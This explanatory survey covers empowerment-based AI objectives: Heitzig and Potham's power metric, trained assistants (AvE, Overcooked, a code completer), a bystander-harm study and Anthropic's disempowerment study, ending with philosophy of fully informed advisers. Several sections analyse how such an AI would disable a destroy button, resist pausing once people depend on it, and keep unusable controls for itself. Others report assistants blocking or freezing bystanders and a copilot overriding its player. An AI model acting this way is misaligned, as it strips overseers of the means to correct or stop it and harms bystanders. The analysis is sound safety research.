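For a person, the measure may count too much as their own. Suppose the AI has memorised the code to the cabinet and will recite it on request, which takes one step. Without the note, the person can ask for the code and then enter it, so the goal is two steps away and worth 0.9² = 0.81. The next table compares this case with two others, including one in which a locksmith can open the cabinet ten steps from now.

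| What the person can use once the note is gone | Value of opening the cabinet | Loss | The AI keeps the note if β is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| The keypad only | 0.009 | 0.891 | 0.112 |
| A locksmith | 0.349 | 0.551 | 0.18 |
| The AI's answer | 0.81 | 0.09 | 1.11 |

The AI's offer to help makes the loss about ten times smaller, so for most ordinary weights the AI throws the note away. The person can still open the cabinet almost as quickly as before, but only while the AI is running, remembers the code and is willing to say it. The AI's offer also makes the loss smaller under the human power metric. If the person's only other goal is to leave things as they are, losing the note lowers the metric by about 0.13 bits when the AI will answer and 0.86 bits when it won't.

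Leaving the AI's help out of the measure would cause a different problem. If the note had disappeared years ago, an AI that knew the code could raise the value of the goal from 0.009 to 0.81 by answering. A measure of what the person can do alone would not count this increase, so the AI would have no reason to answer. Heitzig and Potham therefore calculate people's capabilities from what the AI will actually do.

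Since their metric doesn't count the AI's own means, the AI can also end up with most of the power. In an example from their 2025 paper, a robot opens a series of boxes full of switches that each control some part of the world. Fewer than half of the switches in each box have labels that a person can read. The robot hands those over and keeps the rest, because handing over a switch that the person can't use would only delay the next box. It has no reason to use the switches it keeps, but it would flip them if it had to do so to get to the next box.

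### Pausing and destroying the AI

If people's power depends on the AI's help, switching the AI off lowers their power. Heitzig and Potham analysed how this affects an AI that maximises their metric and can enable or disable a pause button and a destroy button, when one person can press whichever buttons work. They found that the AI usually enables the pause button, because it gives the person an extra choice and a pause is temporary. The AI usually disables the destroy button, because pressing it would deprive the person of the AI's help for good.

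The conditions are easier to see with numbers. Suppose the person has 100 options with the AI's help and 90 without it, and each working button adds one. With one person and ξ × η = 1, each moment adds 1 divided by the number of options to a total that the AI tries to keep small:

Buttons disabled: 1/100 = 0.0100

Pause button enabled, AI running: 1/101 ≈ 0.0099

Pause button enabled, AI paused: 1/91 ≈ 0.0110

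Enabling the button improves the total by about 0.0001 for each step on which the AI runs and worsens it by about 0.0010 for each step on which it is paused. The AI therefore enables the button if it expects to spend less than about one step in eleven paused. With x options without the AI and y with it, the limit on the chance p of a pause is:

p < (x + 1)/(γᵣ × y × (y − x))

The limit falls quickly as the person comes to rely on the AI. The middle column below uses this formula with y = 100 and γᵣ = 0.99:

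| Options without the AI | Highest chance of a pause that the AI permits, if the button adds one option | The same, if the button doubles the options |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 9% | any |
| 50 | 1% | any |
| 10 | 0.1% | 11% |

The last column is there because the 2026 paper is inconsistent about how much power a working button adds. It describes each working button as adding one bit, which would double the number of options, but the formulas in its proof add a single option. Doubling better fits the metric's rule for unrelated parts of life, since the person could combine each of the 100 options with a running or a paused AI. With doubling, the AI would be far more willing to accept a pause.

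Heitzig and Potham calculated in 2025 that, with 100 options and a 1% chance per step for each button, the AI would disable both buttons only if the person had about one option without it. The formulas in the 2026 proof raise this threshold to about 49 options. An AI that has made itself responsible for half of what a person can do might therefore refuse to be paused.

The limit for the destroy button is much stricter. Under the 2026 formulas, with 90 options without the AI and a 5% chance of a pause, the AI enables the destroy button only if the chance that the person uses it is below about 0.09% per step. If each button doubled the options, the limit would be about 0.4%.

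The cabinet and the buttons are connected. An AI that throws away notes because it can recite what was on them lowers x without lowering y much. The person barely notices the change while the AI is running, but each step makes the AI less willing to let the person pause it. No single step looks like a grab for power, and each one hardly lowers the metric.

The model also assumes that the person presses the buttons with fixed probabilities, whatever the AI is doing. In practice, people switch a machine off mostly because something has gone wrong with it. An AI that always expects to be helpful can see a pause only as an interruption of its help.

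### Assuming that the AI may fail or turn harmful

As a remedy, Heitzig and Potham propose two changes to the AI's model of the world, meant to make it plan as if it might stop being helpful. They have not tested either change or proved what it would do.

One change gives the AI a chance δ, at each step, of breaking down and doing nothing from then on. In the cabinet example, suppose δ is 1%. If the person wants to open the cabinet immediately, this makes almost no difference. If they first need it after 100 steps, the probability that the AI is still working is 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37. Without the note, the goal is then worth 0.37 × 0.81 + 0.63 × 0.009 ≈ 0.30, so the loss is about 0.60 instead of 0.09. This gives the AI a much stronger reason to keep the note.

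The AI also has to give weight to a time that far ahead. Heitzig and Potham require δ to be larger than 1 − γᵣ, so that the breakdown is likely to come before discounting makes the future unimportant. A δ of 1% is large enough when γᵣ = 0.999, but not when γᵣ = 0.9, because the AI would then give almost no weight to someone who needs the cabinet 100 steps from now.

The other change adds a small chance that the AI becomes permanently corrupt. The calculation flips the sign of the power score at that point, so the present AI plans for a later self that might try to minimise people's power. This gives the present AI a reason to leave people with means that work against that later self.

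A made-up calculation suggests that even a small chance can matter. Take the person with 50 options without the AI, and suppose that the AI expects to spend 5% of its time paused. According to the table, it disables the pause button if the button adds only one option. Now suppose that a harmful AI would leave the person with 5 options, and that the person would pause it at once if they could. If c is the chance that the AI is harmful, the totals per step are:

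Button disabled: (1 − c)/100 + c/5

Button enabled: (1 − c) × (0.95/101 + 0.05/51) + c/51

The second total is lower when c is above about 0.21%, so a chance of one in 400 (0.25%) is enough for the AI to enable the button.

The calculation assumes that the button still works after the AI has turned harmful. In Heitzig and Potham's model, the AI can disable a button whenever the person hasn't just pressed it, and a corrupt AI would do so at the first opportunity. Planning for corruption therefore gives the AI a reason to put the button out of its own reach beforehand. In the cabinet example, a corrupt AI could refuse to recite the code or throw away a note on the desk, so it is safer to have the person memorise the code while the AI is still willing to help.

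## Training assistants on estimates of human empowerment

The cabinet and pause button examples are simple enough to work out by hand, but a real kitchen is too complex. Someone who can choose among five moves at each step has 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion, possible sequences of twenty moves. Finding the best sequence for every goal would also require a model of how the kitchen, the assistant and everyone else in the room respond. Heitzig and Potham say that training such a model is difficult and leave it outside the scope of their 2026 paper.

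Researchers who train assistants to empower people replace the hypothetical optimal agent with a stand-in that they can simulate or record. The assistant maximises the empowerment estimated from this stand-in, so any false assumption about the stand-in becomes part of the assistant's objective.

### A person who moves at random

*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) estimates a person's empowerment by simulating random moves. In its grid world, heavy blocks trap a simulated person, and an assistant can move the blocks but doesn't know where the person wants to go. The assistant simulates 1,000 sequences of the person's moves, counts the distinct final arrangements of person and blocks, and uses the logarithm of that count as its estimate.

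Du and colleagues compared it with an assistant that guesses the person's goal from their moves. The table gives the share of 100 trials in which the person reached the goal, and the average number of steps when they did:

| Assistant | Person shut in a corner | Person shut in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses between two goals, one of them right | 100%, 4.35 steps | 100%, 2.57 steps |
| Guesses between two goals, both wrong | 92%, 4.51 steps | 55%, 3.3 steps |
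| Guesses among all squares | 90%, 4.35 steps | 50%, 2.27 steps |
| Counts end states | 100%, 5.24 steps | 100%, 4.8 steps |
| Measures the spread of end states | 99%, 8.79 steps | 100%, 6.71 steps |

Guessing the person's goal works best when the list of possible goals is short and correct. When it isn't, the assistant sometimes puts a block on the goal itself. The person then waits beside the block, which gives the assistant no new evidence, and they stay stuck until time runs out.

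The last row is a shortcut for worlds with too many states to count. It uses the variance of the end positions, which is quick to compute but can be a poor guide to empowerment. Suppose one corridor has eight doors a metre apart and another has two doors ten metres apart. If a person is equally likely to end up at any door, the first corridor gives 3 bits of empowerment and a variance of 5.25, while the second gives 1 bit and a variance of 25. A wind that blows a helpless person three metres left or right at random gives 0 bits and a variance of 9. Du and colleagues acknowledge that the shortcut assumes equal noise everywhere.

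They then tried the shortcut with 20 real people playing Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player uses thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. A copilot program could change the player's commands. It had access to the last 20 commands but not to the flags' location. Each person played 50 games with a copilot rewarded for landings and 50 with one that also received a small bonus for variance. Players landed successfully in 17% of games with the first copilot and 33% with the second.

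Players said the second copilot steadied the craft but took away some of their sideways control. They rated their control at 4.7 out of 7, against 3.6 with the other copilot, but the difference was not significant once Du and colleagues corrected for the number of survey questions. The goal of the game is to land, but when the researchers gave the bonus too much weight, the copilot overrode the player and hovered, because a hovering craft can still reach more places than a landed one.

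A person who acts at random also never reads anything. In the cabinet example, such a person has a 1 in 1,000 chance of opening the lock on each try, whether the note is on the desk or in the bin. An assistant that uses this stand-in for the human would throw the note away, as it would for someone who already knew the code.

### A person who behaves as they do now

Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, use the person's actual behaviour instead. Their measure, effective empowerment, is the mutual information between what the person does now and the state of the world some random number of steps later. At each step, the assistant's reward is an estimate of:

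log₂(probability of the later state given the person's action/probability of the later state without knowing the action)

Suppose a dish ends up in the oven 90% of the time when the cook reaches for the oven door and 45% of the time overall. If the cook reaches for the door and the dish goes in, the assistant's reward is log₂(0.90/0.45) = 1 bit. If the assistant always puts the dish in the oven, whatever the cook does, both probabilities are 1 and the reward is zero, because the result doesn't depend on the cook.

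Neural networks learn the two probabilities from recordings. Each network receives a moment from a recording and a batch of later states, and learns to pick the state that actually followed. Only one network also receives the person's action, and the difference between the networks' scores estimates the logarithm above. This method doesn't require simulating futures or writing a model of the person by hand.

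The drawback is that a choice counts only if the person sometimes makes it differently, because mutual information can't exceed the entropy of the person's actions. If someone orders tea nine times out of ten and coffee otherwise, the choice adds at most 0.47 bits, although the channel capacity is 1 bit. If they always order tea, it adds nothing, and the assistant can take coffee off the menu without lowering the estimate. It can likewise take away a homeowner's option to sell if the homeowner has never considered selling.

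Myers and colleagues prove a link between this measure and what people want. When the horizon is long enough:

√(effective empowerment) ≤ (β/e) × (the person's average reward)

Here β again measures how reliably the person chooses, and e is about 2.718. Raising effective empowerment therefore raises a lower bound on the average reward over goals spread evenly across all states, and every state must be reachable. In Turner's Damage world, an average of this kind gave almost no information about the goal the designers intended.

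The main test was Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen. The simulated human cook had learned by imitation. The table gives the average scores:

| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Inferring the cook's reward | Variance | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

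The random assistant is the fairer comparison because it did about as well as the two older methods in Coordination Ring and far better than both in Cramped Room. Myers and colleagues' assistant beat it by 21% to 40%. In one game, their assistant waited for the cook to put an onion in an empty pot and then added another to the same pot, although a second pot was nearly full. Adding to the cook's pot made the cook's action matter more, though finishing the other pot might have been quicker.

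Myers and colleagues did not run tests with real people. They also warn that a goal can conflict with empowerment when pursuing it closes off other options. Having a child, for example, limits the kinds of holiday a family can take, but an assistant should not discourage people from having children for that reason. The hovering spacecraft example involves the same conflict, with less at stake.

### Leaving the decisions to the programmer

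*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to an assistant that suggests code as someone types. Such assistants often start well but go on to make decisions that belong to the programmer, who then has to find and delete the wrong part. Ellis and colleagues want the assistant to write the routine code and stop when the programmer has a real choice to make.

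They find these places with an upper bound. Given the text so far, the effective empowerment of writing the next token is:

I(next token; later text) = H(next token) − H(next token | later text) ≤ H(next token)

If the next token is easy to predict, its entropy is low, so the programmer loses little influence by letting the assistant write it. To estimate the entropy, Ellis and colleagues ask how probable a language model finds the text that actually came next. They take a finished program, cut it at a random point, and choose the longest continuation for which:

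−log₂(probability of the continuation) < η

The assistant learns to write that continuation and then stop. The threshold η sets how much of the writing it may take over. In the simulations η was 0.32 bits, which allows a continuation as long as its total probability is above 80%. Three tokens with a probability of 0.95 each have a total probability of 0.86, or 0.22 bits, so they are allowed. If the fourth token is equally likely to be either of two options, the total rises to 1.22 bits, so the continuation ends after the third token.

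With real people, η was 4, which allows any continuation with a probability above 1 in 16. In the same example, the continuation could include three choices between two equally likely options and stop before a fourth. The program's author made those choices in the training data, but in use the assistant has to make them itself, so this version takes over more than boilerplate.

This training required no human labeling. The programs came from the language model Gemma rather than from people. Ellis and colleagues used Gemma's solutions to 4,138 competition problems without checking whether they worked.

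In the simulations, a language model also played the programmer, writing up to ten tokens at a time and accepting or rejecting each suggestion. The table shows the share of 554 problems that this simulated programmer solved. The alternatives were the untrained assistant, with or without a length limit, and assistants trained to write continuations of fixed or random length.

| Assistant | Simulated programmer | Predictable text | Best alternative |
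|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | Gemma | 17.6% | 7.0% |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | Larger Llama | 28.2% | 17.0% |
| Qwen, 8 billion parameters | Gemma | 17.8% | 10.1% |
| Qwen, 8 billion parameters | Larger Llama | 21.8% | 19.8% |
| Qwen, 14 billion parameters | Gemma | 17.0% | 10.1% |
| Qwen, 14 billion parameters | Larger Llama | 24.9% | 17.4% |

The method came first in all six cases, but the smaller Qwen assistant's lead shrank from 7.7 points to 2.0 when the simulated programmer changed. The standard errors are nearly two points, so the 2.0-point lead could easily be due to chance. The tables don't include results for a simulated programmer working alone.

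Eighteen people then tried the Llama assistant on one of two Python problems, such as simulating a player who walks across a grid containing lava. They worked alone for 25 minutes, then spent 15 minutes with the Llama assistant and 15 minutes with an untrained assistant whose suggestions could be up to 20 tokens long. The order of the assistants was random, and participants didn't know which one they were using.

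| Measure | Predictable text | Untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| People who would most enjoy using it | 14 of 18 | 4 of 18 |
| People who found it more relevant | 11 of 18 | 7 of 18 |
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Average length of a suggestion | 43.6 characters | 82.2 characters |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

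The preference is statistically significant, but the difference in relevance isn't. The other figures are less favourable to the new assistant than they look. People accepted a larger share of its suggestions but fewer in total, about 17 each compared with 21 for the old one. They also deleted fewer characters, but the suggestions were about half as long. Relative to the average suggestion length, people deleted about 22% with the new assistant and 16% with the old one, though this is a rough comparison because accepted suggestions may differ in length from the rest. The study shows that people like an assistant that interrupts less, but it doesn't report whether they solved more of the problem with it.

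### Whether predictable text is unimportant text

Ellis and colleagues describe their assistant as one that "completes the obvious and no more". This divides the work well only if people don't mind giving up the obvious parts.

The bound guarantees that low entropy means low effective empowerment, but a choice can have high entropy without mattering. For example, a password of ten random letters carries 47 bits, yet most people would happily let a program choose it. So the rule can leave a person with tedious work because that work is hard to predict.

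The opposite error, making a predictable but important choice for someone, is more serious. If 99 people in 100 tick a consent box, the tick carries only 0.014 bits of information, and the assistant may learn to tick it for everyone. The entropy depends on how often people choose each option, not on the consequences for someone who would have chosen differently. A programmer might likewise want to decide whether to include a line that deletes old files, even if the line is easy to predict.

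The rule works worst for people who make unusual choices. Suppose nine programmers in ten sort a list in ascending order and one sorts it in descending order. The rule uses the probability of the text that actually came next, not the entropy of the choice, which is 0.47 bits and above the threshold of 0.32. In the nine common programs, the text that came next scores 0.15 bits, so the assistant learns to write the ascending sort. In the tenth it scores 3.3 bits, so the continuation stops before the choice and the assistant never practises the descending sort. As a result, the tenth programmer has to notice the wrong suggestion every time.

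Much of this doesn't show up in competition problems, because every programmer has the same goal and a test decides whether the program works. Ellis and colleagues leave more general programming to later work and expect the method to suit writing assistance too. But in a letter of condolence, the predictable sentences may be the ones a person most wants to write themselves.

### When helping one person blocks another

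All these assistants help one person in a world with no one else they could harm. *When Empowerment Disempowers* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) adds a bystander, whom the assistant is not instructed to help. Both people take the shortest route to a star. In some grids, they first collect a key. They can stand on the star together, so both can succeed.

The assistant estimates how much the user's next move affects where the user will be several steps later, assuming that everyone moves at random after that move. This makes people look less capable than they are. If someone in an open corridor steps left or right, their position one step later shows which they chose, so the estimate is 1 bit. With random moves afterwards, it falls to 0.5 bits after two steps and 0.31 after three. A person walking to a door would keep going the same way, and the effect would stay at 1 bit.

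Yang and colleagues also tried three other measures: the variance from *AvE*, the number of squares the user could reach, and the entropy of the user's later position. In each of four example grids, all four measures led the assistant to reduce the bystander's empowerment. In one grid the user starts shut in a corner, and the assistant frees the user by pushing a box into a hallway that the bystander needs. Stepping aside without touching the box would have helped the user just as much. When the assistant could push boxes but not pull them, the user gained less and the bystander lost about as much.

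In another grid, the assistant could freeze the bystander for four steps, and it did so more often as training went on. The two people can't walk through each other, so a frozen bystander was presumably less often in the way.

The researchers then moved the key and the star around the first grid to make 110 versions. The bystander lost empowerment in 106 of them. In the other four the star was in the hallway, where the assistant could not put the box. All the versions have the same walls and boxes, and Yang and colleagues chose a layout with a bottleneck, so the 106 figure doesn't show how often an assistant would harm bystanders in an ordinary house.

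They also prove a condition for such harm. Suppose an assistant makes five more blocking moves than a reference assistant would, and each lowers the bystander's empowerment by at least 0.4 bits. The bystander is then worse off unless everything else the assistant does differently raises their empowerment by at least 2 bits. The condition does little to predict harm, because those other gains are hard to know before the assistant has run.

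One remedy is to add the bystander's empowerment to the user's in the assistant's objective. This raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of the 106 harmful versions and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user collected less reward and the bystander collected more. Yang and colleagues leave open whether that is a failure, since it depends on whose interests the assistant should serve. This approach also requires the assistant to know what every bystander can do, which would be hard in a place like a hospital corridor.

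### Lost influence in real conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. Anthropic had not trained Claude on an empowerment estimate, so the study provides a baseline that such training would have to improve on.

Sharma and colleagues define a person as disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs are false, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions don't fit their values. This definition doesn't involve channel capacity. A transcript seldom reveals a person's values, so the study mostly rated the potential for disempowerment. One language model discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one rated the rest from none to severe. More than 95% of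 its ratings were within one level of a human's, which is a loose standard on a four-level scale.

| What the models found | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs about reality | 0.076% |
| Signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% |
| Signs that the user had acted against their own values | 0.018% |
| Signs that the user was severely vulnerable | about 0.3% |

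A service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of the kind in the first row. The risk also depends heavily on the subject. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software, which made up about 40% of all conversations. Coding is therefore one of the safer subjects for testing an assistant, but results there may not carry over to personal advice.

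Some users asked the assistant to write complete messages to partners or relatives, then sent them unchanged. A few came back and expressed regret, saying things like "it wasn't me".

Approval ratings would not have revealed the problem early. Users gave more thumbs-up than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion. Ratings fell below average only where there were signs that users had acted or judged against their own values, and stayed above average where users had adopted a distorted belief. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which predicts which answers people will like and is used to guide training. On 360 prompts written to invite disempowering answers, choosing the answers it scored highest did not reduce the share of disempowering answers or substantially increase it.

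In a separate set of more than 500,000 rated conversations, moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers can't say whether this was because of changes in the models, the users or the users' willingness to confide.

The study provides little evidence about anyone's long-term ability to choose, because it examines each conversation separately. Someone who asks for help writing one message a day for a year appears as 365 conversations, each of which may look harmless. The definition also covers what happens to people rather than what they remain able to do, so someone who regrets sending a message could meet it, but someone who has gradually lost the ability to write one would not.

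### Checks for later trials

A designer can start by changing the person assumed in training. The smaller Qwen assistant lost most of its lead when another model played the programmer, and real people differ more than two language models do. Two trials from 2026 replaced a simulated user with real people, though neither trained its assistant on empowerment. In *Exploratory, Communicative, and Deployable* (2026), an agent that finds and handles objects succeeded in 27 of 50 tasks with a human user and 29 with a simulated one. But the human's replies averaged 4.3 words, compared with 30.2 for the simulated user, and the agent did worse mainly when a short reply didn't identify the right object.

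In *InteractiveWorld* (2026), human participants carried out 36 tasks with an AI assistant's help. Any two participants both succeeded or both failed on 30 or 31 of the tasks. With one of the assistants, a simulated participant matched the human results about as often, which is encouraging for simulations of an average user. The researchers plan to add simulated users with different personalities and skill levels. This variety matters even more for an empowerment assistant, because assumptions about the user are part of its objective.

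A simulation can easily include bystanders. The designer runs the same world with the trained assistant and with a reference assistant, then compares what everyone else can do. For a coding assistant, a bystander might be a colleague who has to maintain the program next year.

Trials also need to test people without the assistant. Du's players practised alone before they used a copilot, and Ellis's programmers worked alone before they tried either assistant, but neither study reports how they did alone afterwards. A trial could end by giving people a new problem to solve without the assistant, and compare their results with those of people who had spent the same time practising alone. That would measure how much a person can do when the AI is off, which in the pause-button calculation determined whether the AI would let the person pause it.

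## Asking what a fully informed self would advise

An assistant that maximises empowerment does not need to judge which options are worth having, so it could favour a lamp with 1,024 colours over a switch that calls a nurse. An idealised adviser, a better-informed version of the person, would compare the two directly and say which one the actual person should want.

Philosophers developed the idea as an account of what is good for a person. On the simplest such account, whatever someone wants is good for them. That account fails when someone wants to drink a glass of petrol because they think it is gin, an example from Bernard Williams discussed in *Too many cooks* (Horne, 2022). It also leaves out things a person would like but has never tried. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel, 2009) gives the example of someone who has no wish for pineapple but would love it after one taste.

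Full-information accounts are instead based on what the person would want if they knew the relevant facts. Henry Sidgwick considered a version in 1874. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt built a form of utilitarianism on the idea, measuring people's welfare by what they would want if fully informed.

### Why the informed self gives advice

*Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer, 2011) shows that a person must meet many conditions to count as fully informed. To choose well between two films, a person needs facts about both, the ability to understand those facts, and some idea of how each film would affect them. Choosing between lives requires the same things, so the informed self would need experience of every life open to the person, and intellectual powers that the person lacks.

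A fully informed self's desires for itself are a poor guide for anyone less informed. Muehlhauser and Williamson (2013), in *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, give the example of someone who wants to see a film and should look up when it starts. The informed self already knows the time, so it has no desire to look it up. In Shemmer's example, a labourer's informed self has discovered the joy of proving theorems and wants a hard problem to work on, which would not benefit the labourer.

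Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, avoids this by asking instead what an informed self, A+, would want the actual person, A, to want, or to seek, if A+ were in A's actual condition and circumstances. A+ has complete and vivid knowledge of A's body, mind, history and surroundings, has unlimited powers of thought and imagination, and makes no errors in choosing means to ends.

His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie-Plus knows that Lonnie is dehydrated, that milk would make this worse, and that clear liquids would help. It also knows how unpleasant Lonnie would find them. Given all this, Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want clear liquids, whatever it would choose to drink itself.

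Asking what an adviser would want also helps with the cabinet example. A hypothetical person who knew the code lost nothing when the AI threw the note away, but an adviser who knows the code can take into account that the actual person doesn't, and so would want them to keep the note. This works only if the adviser treats the person's ignorance as fixed. If the adviser can use its own knowledge in the advice, it could simply want the person to type 417, and the note would be worthless again.

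Shemmer points out that the adviser also needs a standard for turning its own wishes into advice. John may want his neighbour to clean their shared path more often, but that wish serves John. The adviser's goals can likewise differ from the actual person's. Requiring the adviser to be benevolent would make the definition circular, because benevolence means promoting the person's good, which the adviser's wishes were supposed to define.

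Shemmer instead requires that the adviser be able to justify its advice, at least in principle, to someone the person has good reason to trust. Suppose the informed self undergoes a religious conversion that its information permits but does not require. It might then want the actual person to convert but couldn't show why they should. Shemmer thinks Railton's account is coherent only if read this way, but that it then no longer matches what people ordinarily mean by well-being.

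### How the adviser learns about each life

The adviser might know only facts about each possible life, or it might have lived them all. In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, Sobel (1994) argues that the whole approach is unworkable. According to Muehlhauser and Williamson, he argues this on the grounds that some lives can be evaluated only by living them, and that living one life can leave a person unable to experience another without bias.

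Living every possible life would take abilities far beyond a human's. Twenty yes-or-no decisions lead to 2²⁰ (about a million) possible lives. At 80 years each, living them all would take about 84 million years, and the adviser would have to remember them all well enough to compare them.

The order of the lives also matters. In his 2009 paper, Sobel describes a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best, in which the tester cleanses the person's palate between flavours and varies the order. But Norlin (1995), reviewing a paper by the philosopher Connie Rosati, notes that living a life can give someone new tastes, whereas eating liquorice ice cream doesn't.

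A made-up case shows how the order can reverse the advice. A person can stay in their home town, which offers company worth 10 and independence worth 4, or go to sea, which offers company worth 4 and independence worth 10. If they give company a weight of w and independence a weight of 1 − w, the two lives are worth:

Home = 10w + 4(1 − w) = 4 + 6w

Sea = 4w + 10(1 − w) = 10 − 6w

Home is better if w is above 0.5. Suppose an adviser starts at 0.5 and lives both lives. The first life moves w by 0.3 towards what that life mainly offers. The adviser's character is more settled by the second life, so w moves back by only 0.15.

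| Order of learning | Final w | Home | Sea | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home, then sea | 0.65 | 7.9 | 6.1 | Stay at home |
| Sea, then home | 0.35 | 6.1 | 7.9 | Go to sea |

Both advisers have lived the same two lives, remember them and calculate correctly, yet they give opposite advice. The order in which they lived them determines the advice whenever the starting weight is between 0.35 and 0.65. Someone with a stronger preference gets the same advice either way, so the method is least reliable for undecided people, who have the most reason to seek advice.

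Living a certain life can also make someone prefer the alternative. Bykvist, in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, considers a person who would prefer being single if they married and being married if they stayed single. An adviser who had lived one of these lives would recommend the other.

### Sobel's objections and a parliament of selves

Sobel thinks the most plausible way to avoid this bias is amnesia. The adviser forgets each life before starting the next, and all the memories return at the end. But he worries that suddenly remembering a life from a very different point of view may be quite unlike living it, so the adviser could still misjudge it. In the example above, nothing determines what w should be once both sets of memories have returned. He also worries that the procedure might drive the adviser mad. A designer could require sanity, but perhaps nobody similar enough to the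 actual person would stay sane.

Another objection, which Sobel calls "too many voices", is that a person's outlook changes over time, so idealising them at 20 and at 60 may produce advisers who disagree. Picking one age seems arbitrary, and combining advice from different ages requires a rule for trade-offs. The claim that all the advisers would agree needs its own argument.

Sobel's last objection is that an adviser used to near-perfection might decide that the actual person, being so limited, would be better off dead. People sometimes judge life after a severe brain injury this way, because they compare it with life before the injury.

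Muehlhauser and Williamson reply with a parliamentary model inspired by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. They were examining coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal for basing an AI's goals on what humanity would want if it knew more and thought faster. In their model, the AI simulates many versions of one person, extrapolated from different starting times and along different paths. Some of these versions then vote on decisions and trade with one another. Voting and trading give the many versions a way to reach a decision, and none of them needs amnesia.

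The choice between home and sea shows what the parliament leaves open. Suppose the person's weight on company is 0.3 at age 20, 0.6 at 40 and 0.7 at 60. From each age, one version lives at home first and another goes to sea first. The table gives each version's vote and the margin between the two lives:

| Starting age | Home first | Sea first |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | Sea, by 0.6 | Sea, by 4.2 |
| 40 | Home, by 3.0 | Sea, by 0.6 |
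| 60 | Home, by 4.2 | Home, by 0.6 |

The vote is tied at three each. If the strength of each preference counts, home wins by 7.8 to 5.4. If the designer replaces the two versions aged 60 with two more aged 20, sea wins by five votes to one. Trading votes can break a tie when there are several decisions. The 40-year-old who only just prefers the sea could give up that vote in return for support on a decision they care about more.

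Muehlhauser and Williamson acknowledge further problems. If some lives can be judged only by living them, no member of the parliament can compare their life with all the others. If most possible lives would drive the person mad, choosing members at random could produce a parliament of mad members. Accurate simulations might themselves be beings with moral claims. Muehlhauser and Williamson also think the worry about advising death may still apply.

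Commenters on their article offered two answers to that worry. First, an adviser who finds the human condition poor would recommend improving it, if possible, before recommending death. Second, the adviser could judge how good a life is in itself, without counting how far it falls short of the adviser's own as a loss. People tend to weigh losses more heavily than gains, but this makes their choices inconsistent, so a designer would have to correct it anyway.

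In *Against utilitarianism*, the writer Gwern disputes an earlier premise of Sobel's argument, that the adviser must never make a mistake. Gwern argues that any moral system can face a question it can't answer reliably, such as whether a bomb will explode when its trigger depends on whether a computer program ever finishes. Gwern also describes a thesis by Stephen Campbell, who proposes comparing lives in pairs and accepting a ranking that is accurate without being perfectly precise.

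This is a good reply for a designer who uses the adviser to estimate what is good for a person. It is less useful to a philosopher who defines a person's good by the adviser's wishes, because then the adviser cannot be wrong about it. Muehlhauser and Williamson make the same distinction. A definition of a person's good needs to give a plausible answer in every case, while a method of estimating it can tolerate some errors.

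### Whether the advice has any authority

Making the adviser more capable also makes it less like the person it advises. In *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), Rosati argued that the actual person may then have no reason to listen. Norlin illustrates Rosati's argument with a person who bluntly tells friends about their faults. The adviser must be able to feel for the friends to understand how this hurts them. But a person without that empathy may not care what an empathetic adviser wants, just as someone who hates chocolate need not order chocolate pie merely because an imaginary chocolate-loving self would want it. Shemmer quotes Rosati's remark that the person may "contend that the fully informed person [is] not really her".

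Rosati also doubted that the idea of such an adviser makes sense. She argued that to appreciate both a life of sympathy and a life of deliberate insensitivity, the adviser would have to adapt so completely to each that it would have no personality left on which to base a preference. Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that such a being is hard to imagine, not that it is impossible.

Several replies defend the adviser's authority. Rosati allows that the informed self need not be the same person in the ordinary sense, as long as it addresses the concerns that made the person seek a better-informed view. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, counts a person's ideals among their motivations, so a callous person who would like to become kinder has a reason to listen to a kinder self. This reply doesn't help with a callous person who is content to stay that way.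 Sarch (2010) rejects the requirement behind the objection, that something can be good for a person only if they can care about it. He concludes that five arguments that Rosati gives for this requirement all fail.

As a compromise, Norlin suggests giving the adviser only what the person is capable of knowing, which would keep the two closer together. But Don Loeb's *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, also from 1995, points to a difficulty with limiting the information. If the adviser knows only the science of the person's own day, what is good for the person depends on when they live. Smoking could then have been good for someone in 1900 simply because nobody knew enough about lung cancer.

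Loeb also objects to removing the limit, because learning enough could take many lifetimes and the adviser's judgement might keep changing as it learned more. Gwern replies that these are human limits, which a sufficiently powerful adviser would not share. Loeb had answered such replies by appealing to the laws of psychology, but Gwern considers human psychology only one of many kinds that physics allows. This may show that the adviser could exist, but it doesn't answer Rosati's question of whether the adviser would still speak for the person.

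### Why idealise at all

Many full-information accounts hold that a person's informed wishes make things good for them. In *Why Idealize?* (2005), David Enoch asked why anyone who believes this should improve the wishes first. Replacing a watch's flat battery to get the right time makes sense, he pointed out, only because there is a correct time that doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, a flat battery would not be a fault.

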